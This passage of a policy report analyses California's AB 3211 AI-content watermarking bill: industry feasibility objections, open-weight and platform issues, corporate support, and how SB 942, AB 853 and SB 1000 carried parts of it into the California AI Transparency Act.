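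But most genuine photographs would have carried the same label, at least until marking cameras became common. People might have learned to ignore it, as the coalition predicted, or they might have taken it seriously and begun to doubt ordinary photographs. Arosha Bandara of the Open University, who studies AI labels, described the second outcome to the Post as a "potential dystopia" in which people must mistrust everything until someone authenticates it. Höltervennhoff and colleagues tested labels about AI, not a label meaning that the origin was unknown, so their results don't show which reaction would have been more common. An experiment completed in one sitting also can't show whether people would stop noticing labels after a year of scrolling past them.

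The evidence on durability supports the critics on metadata and the supporters on watermarks that only have to survive ordinary sharing. It doesn't show how well current watermarks resist a skilled attacker. The platform audits support the case for a mandate, because companies missed marks they could have read, but the low rate for real deepfakes suggests that a mandate to read marks would still have left many unlabeled. The experiments partly support both sides, because labels made people warier of false claims with AI images but more trusting of false claims with real ones. It is unknown whether an "unknown provenance" label would have reduced that misplaced trust or whether people would have stopped noticing it.

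## Whether companies could comply, and what later California law kept

The companies that would have had to add and display the marks argued mostly about whether AB 3211's requirements were feasible and how much compliance would cost. Several of their objections were fair in April but no longer applied by August, so it matters which version of the bill each critic had read.

### Who stood where

The bill's early support came from civic groups. In April 2024 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed five supporters, including CITED, the California Voter Foundation and Courage California. By June the Senate Judiciary Committee listed 15, including SEIU California, the Center for Countering Digital Hate and San Francisco's Board of Supervisors. CITED wrote that European regulators who had worked on the AI Act had contributed ideas, and that California could change practice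 nationwide while Congress did nothing.

The industry coalition led by TechNet opposed the bill from its first hearing to its last week. Oakland Privacy's position in April was "support if amended", but by June it opposed the bill, objecting to the blanket requirements and asking for wording that favored no particular technology. The August amendments partly met that request by accepting metadata and fingerprints as well as watermarks. But platforms would still have had to label nearly everything, and Oakland Privacy remained opposed.

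Wicks rewrote the bill so often that critics had trouble keeping up. In its floor alert on the 18 April text, TechNet objected to two rules that the amendments of that day had removed. One let platforms study users' typing rhythm, and the other gave independent researchers access to data. Senate Judiciary staff relayed complaints that nobody could work through the June text in the eight days between the amendments and the hearing.

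### Text, small developers and a moving standard

Text was the easiest problem to fix. In April the industry coalition wrote that compliance was impossible because no program could watermark text. Google announced a text watermark in May, and on 11 June TechNet (2024) wrote instead that the technique was "still in its infancy" and compliance "nearly impossible".

Ball's argument, based on the 24 June version, was better. A text watermark is a pattern in word choice, so a user can destroy it unknowingly by editing a paragraph. Ball also noted that the bill covered AI models that generate DNA sequences, which are written as strings of letters. Watermarking such a sequence could mean altering the genome of an organism that a laboratory planned to create. The August text dropped the duty to watermark text, and the coalition no longer mentioned it in its letter that month.

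The bill never set a minimum size for AI providers. As Ball noted, the June rules applied equally to a graduate student with a small DNA model and to a trillion-dollar company. The August text covered only systems that could produce realistic false depictions, which excluded the DNA model, but a student who released an image generator would still have had to comply.

But compliance had become much cheaper by then. The March text would have required detection tools that could check hundreds or thousands of items a minute, and Assembly staff expected the cost to keep all but large, established companies out of the market. The committee cut that requirement in April. Under the August text, a small developer could use another company's marking technology and detection tool and rely on that company's testing. Compliance would have been manageable for the student, although an honest mistake could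 still have brought a fine of up to $25,000.

Ball also asked what would happen if the industry settled on a watermark by July 2026 and someone invented a stronger one six months later. The June text didn't say whether every company would then have to switch, or how soon. The August text largely answered this by letting companies follow accepted industry standards.

### Existing models and open weights

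The most alarming claim about AB 3211 was that it would ban every AI model then in use. The claim came from a clause in the April text on older systems without watermarks. Companies could keep offering these systems only with a 99% accurate decoder or proof that the output couldn't pass as authentic. No one knew how to build such a decoder for text, and any decent chatbot can write text that passes for human work.

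Even in April, the claim was exaggerated for services that companies run on their own servers. The clause applied only to systems without watermarking, so a company could avoid it by adding watermarks before February 2025, which was feasible for images but much harder for text.

The claim was closer to the truth for open-weight models, because a developer can't add anything to copies that people have already downloaded. The clause also protected only providers, so a hosting platform would have had to remove an old model without watermarks even if its maker met the 99% test.

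Wicks removed the clause on 10 June, but some critics were still quoting it that summer. Removing it didn't help the companies, because the general duty to watermark remained. Complying became easier in August, when the bill began to accept metadata. A company can attach metadata to the output of any system it runs, however old, so the claim that the bill amounted to a ban no longer held for systems that companies run themselves.

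Ball raised two further problems for open-weight models. The hosting rule could have forced Hugging Face, the best-known repository of downloadable models, to take down most of its generative models. And a developer couldn't keep a database of everything its model generated, because it can't see what people do with the model on their own computers. The August amendments removed the database requirement and softened the hosting rule.

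The bill's August text still required providers to apply marks that were "difficult to remove or disassociate". The developer of an open-weight model could supply software that marked every picture by default, but a user with some technical skill could delete the marking code. The bill didn't say whether the developer would then have broken the law, so a careful lawyer might have advised against releasing the model in California.

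### Platforms and cameras

On 26 August the coalition thanked Wicks for "significant progress" but still opposed the bill. In its letter, TechNet (2024) dropped its earlier complaints about privacy and fines and focused on platforms, cameras, test reports and the lack of a federal standard.

Since April the coalition had asked for the bill to distinguish images made with a platform's own AI tools from images users upload from elsewhere. A platform can mark its own images as it generates them, but for uploaded images it depends on whatever marks another company has left. The August letter said platforms could not scan and mark everything. It conceded that this "may be close to technically feasible" for images, but not for video or audio.

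The argument that companies could not comply was weaker against the August text than it had been in June. Platforms no longer had to detect unmarked AI content, and they had to read marks only where feasible methods existed. They had to add only details they already knew. The complaint that the bill required too much labeling was fairer. Its rules covered messaging services as well as social media, so a family photograph sent to a relative would probably have needed a label. For years, most labels would have shown only that the platform had no information about the content's origin.

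On cameras, the coalition wrote that only a handful of devices could attach provenance data and that it was unclear whether any video camera could. It suggested requiring each manufacturer to sell at least one product with the feature, so that people who didn't want it wouldn't have to pay for it. This would have been cheap, but it would have left out most of the people the plan was supposed to help, such as someone who happens to record a politician taking a bribe with whatever phone is at hand.

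### Privacy, speech and who would enforce the law

The privacy objection was strongest against the duty on platforms to let users sign genuine content. The bill required a way to do this without disclosing personal information, but the coalition replied that any reliable method of verifying a person would require collecting more data, such as a government ID. That overstates the problem, since a signature can link a picture to a device or an account without naming its owner. However, an anonymous signature also gives viewers less reason to trust the picture. The August amendments dropped the duty.

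Assembly staff wrote that the First Amendment protects a right not to speak, and that a law requiring disclosures from chatbots and in watermarks compels speech. They expected the Assembly Judiciary Committee to examine the constitutional question more closely. The August text removed the chatbot notice but kept the platform labels. Because the bill lapsed, no court ruled on the labels.

Courts have since blocked two of California's 2024 laws on election deepfakes, AB 2655 and AB 2839, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Those laws restrict deceptive political material directly, so the rulings are an imperfect guide to how a court would treat a label recording a file's origin. A requirement to label millions of ordinary photographs "unknown provenance" would have been harder to defend than a requirement that AI companies put a hidden mark in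 their own output.

Assembly staff had doubts about making the Department of Technology the enforcer, but these went unanswered, and the department kept the job in every version of the bill. It would also have received full reports on how testers had defeated a company's marks. The coalition worried that attackers might obtain these reports, and asked for permission to redact sensitive details and for an exemption from California's public records law. The August text protected trade secrets and let companies turn down academics for security reasons, but it had no such protection for reports held by the state. The coalition's objection was reasonable, and a short amendment could have met it.

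In April, June and August, the coalition's first request was that California wait for federal standards. President Biden had ordered the Commerce Department to study watermarking, labeling and detection, and the coalition wanted that work to finish first. The bill's August text made a small concession by tying companies' tests to guidelines from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the department. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, so waiting would probably not have led to a binding rule.

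### Why OpenAI, Adobe and Microsoft backed the bill

In April the Software Alliance (BSA), a trade group, complained to the Assembly privacy committee about how much content companies would have to watermark and about the detection tools they would have to provide. It called the notification and reporting system "unworkable", according to *OpenAI, Microsoft, and Adobe Back California's AI Watermarking Bill* (Jackson, 2024). ITPro's *OpenAI pledges support for AI watermarking rules* reported that BSA's members included Adobe, Microsoft and OpenAI, and that the group was not wholly against watermarks. The committees never listed BSA as an opponent.

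By late August, OpenAI, Adobe and Microsoft had all written in support. Tong reported that Reuters had seen OpenAI's letter, in which its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that new standards could help people "understand the origin of content they find online". TechCrunch saw the letters from Adobe and Microsoft. Microsoft was not on the Senate's 25 August list of supporters, so the evidence for its position is weaker than for the other two.

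The amendments explain most of the change. They removed the reporting system that BSA had called unworkable, narrowed the content the bill covered, and let companies use someone else's detection tool. The bill had also moved closer to what these companies were already doing. Adobe and Microsoft were founders of C2PA, and OpenAI was adopting its metadata. Adobe's Anne Perkins told Jackson that the company had provided technical expertise for the bill.

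A law that steered competitors toward C2PA would have benefited all three companies commercially. OpenAI had a further advantage because the heaviest remaining duties fell on companies that made cameras or ran large social networks, and in 2024 it did neither. This explains Microsoft's position less well, since Microsoft owns LinkedIn and Bing.

At the same time, OpenAI was opposing another California bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers that spent more than $100 million on a model to test its safety. ANSA's *OpenAI opposes California AI bill* (2024) appeared on 23 August, the day of AB 3211's final amendments and three days before Reuters reported OpenAI's support for AB 3211. Jackson reported that two former employees accused OpenAI of opposing even "extremely light-touch requirements", and that the company said this mischaracterized its position. Supporting Wicks's bill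 may have helped OpenAI look open to regulation. It's also unsurprising that a company would support a rule close to its existing plans and oppose one that could impose new obligations on its most expensive models.

### What became law

Ball had advised Wicks to shelve AB 3211 and return with a narrower bill. The Legislature more or less did this, but in three laws that together make up the California AI Transparency Act.

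The first was SB 942, by Senator Josh Becker, which passed in 2024 while AB 3211 lapsed. It covered only AI providers with more than a million monthly visitors or users. They had to put hidden marks in images, video and audio, offer users a visible label, and provide a free detection tool. The marks had to convey the provider's name, the system's name and version, the date and a unique identifier, which was more detail than AB 3211's August text required. SB 942 also barred the tool from revealing personal provenance data and let providers limit access to protect security.

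The same industry coalition opposed SB 942, even though it narrowed the plan to large providers. AB 3211 had left open what happens after a company licenses its system to someone else. Under SB 942, the provider must require licensees to keep the marking function and must revoke the license of anyone it knows has removed it.

In 2025 Wicks introduced AB 853, which revived the other two steps of her plan. From January 2027, large platforms must let users inspect the provenance data attached to content, and may not knowingly remove that data if it follows a widely adopted standard. This applies to genuine recordings as well as AI content, which closes the gap in AB 3211's August text. From the same date, hosting platforms may not knowingly offer AI systems that don't mark their output, a rule closer to AB 3211's June version than to the weaker August one.

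AB 853's requirements for cameras and phones start in January 2028. Manufacturers will have to turn marking on by default, a requirement that AB 3211 dropped in June 2024. This applies only to devices they first produce for sale in California from January 2028 onward. AB 853's definitions exclude companies that only assemble devices.

The providers' duties began on 2 August 2026. SB 1000, also by Becker, became law on 30 September. It removed the million-user threshold, restoring AB 3211's approach to small developers. The version that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analyzed in June also let them direct users to another company's detection tool, as AB 3211 would have done.

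That version also required provenance data to work with widely adopted standards, because AB 853 did not oblige platforms to read any other kind, and a company using its own format could have produced marks that no platform displayed. It also dropped SB 942's requirement that providers offer a visible label. Becker's reason was that people might take unlabeled content to be authentic, which is essentially the implied truth effect.

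The June version of SB 1000 was also easier on open-weight developers. It required them to act only against licensees they could identify and relieved them of any duty to monitor how people used their models. The bill had no registered opposition. CITED and TechNet, which had been on opposite sides in 2024, both took a "support if amended" position.

| AB 3211's August text | California AI Transparency Act |
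|---|---|
| Providers mark AI images, video and audio | Kept, from August 2026 |
| Public detection tool | Kept, from August 2026 |
| No minimum size for providers | SB 942 set a threshold of one million monthly users; SB 1000 removed it |
| Platforms label AI content that carries readable marks | Users can inspect marks on AI and genuine content, from January 2027 |
| "Unknown provenance" label for everything else | No equivalent |
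| Hosted AI systems must allow marking | Hosting platforms may not knowingly offer systems that don't mark output, from January 2027 |
| Optional marks on new recording devices | On by default, from January 2028 |
| Updates for older recording devices | No equivalent |
| Adversarial testing and annual platform reports | No equivalent |
| Ban on tools made to remove marks | No equivalent |
| Department of Technology enforces | Attorney General and city and county lawyers enforce |

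The most important provision that later California law dropped is the "unknown provenance" label. Without it, a platform can show a fake that has no readable marks without warning users that its origin is unknown. Dropping the label also spares platforms the part of AB 3211 that they had most reason to call excessive. Later law also dropped adversarial testing, so the state will not get regular reports on how easily people can defeat the marks.

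AB 853 lets a platform meet its duty by allowing users to download content with the provenance data attached, and copyright owners privately told Wicks that they feared piracy. In April 2026, before the platform rules took effect, Wicks proposed AB 2713 to make such downloads subject to federal copyright law. Committee staff recommended going further and letting users download only the provenance data. They also proposed barring platforms from removing that data from files users download.
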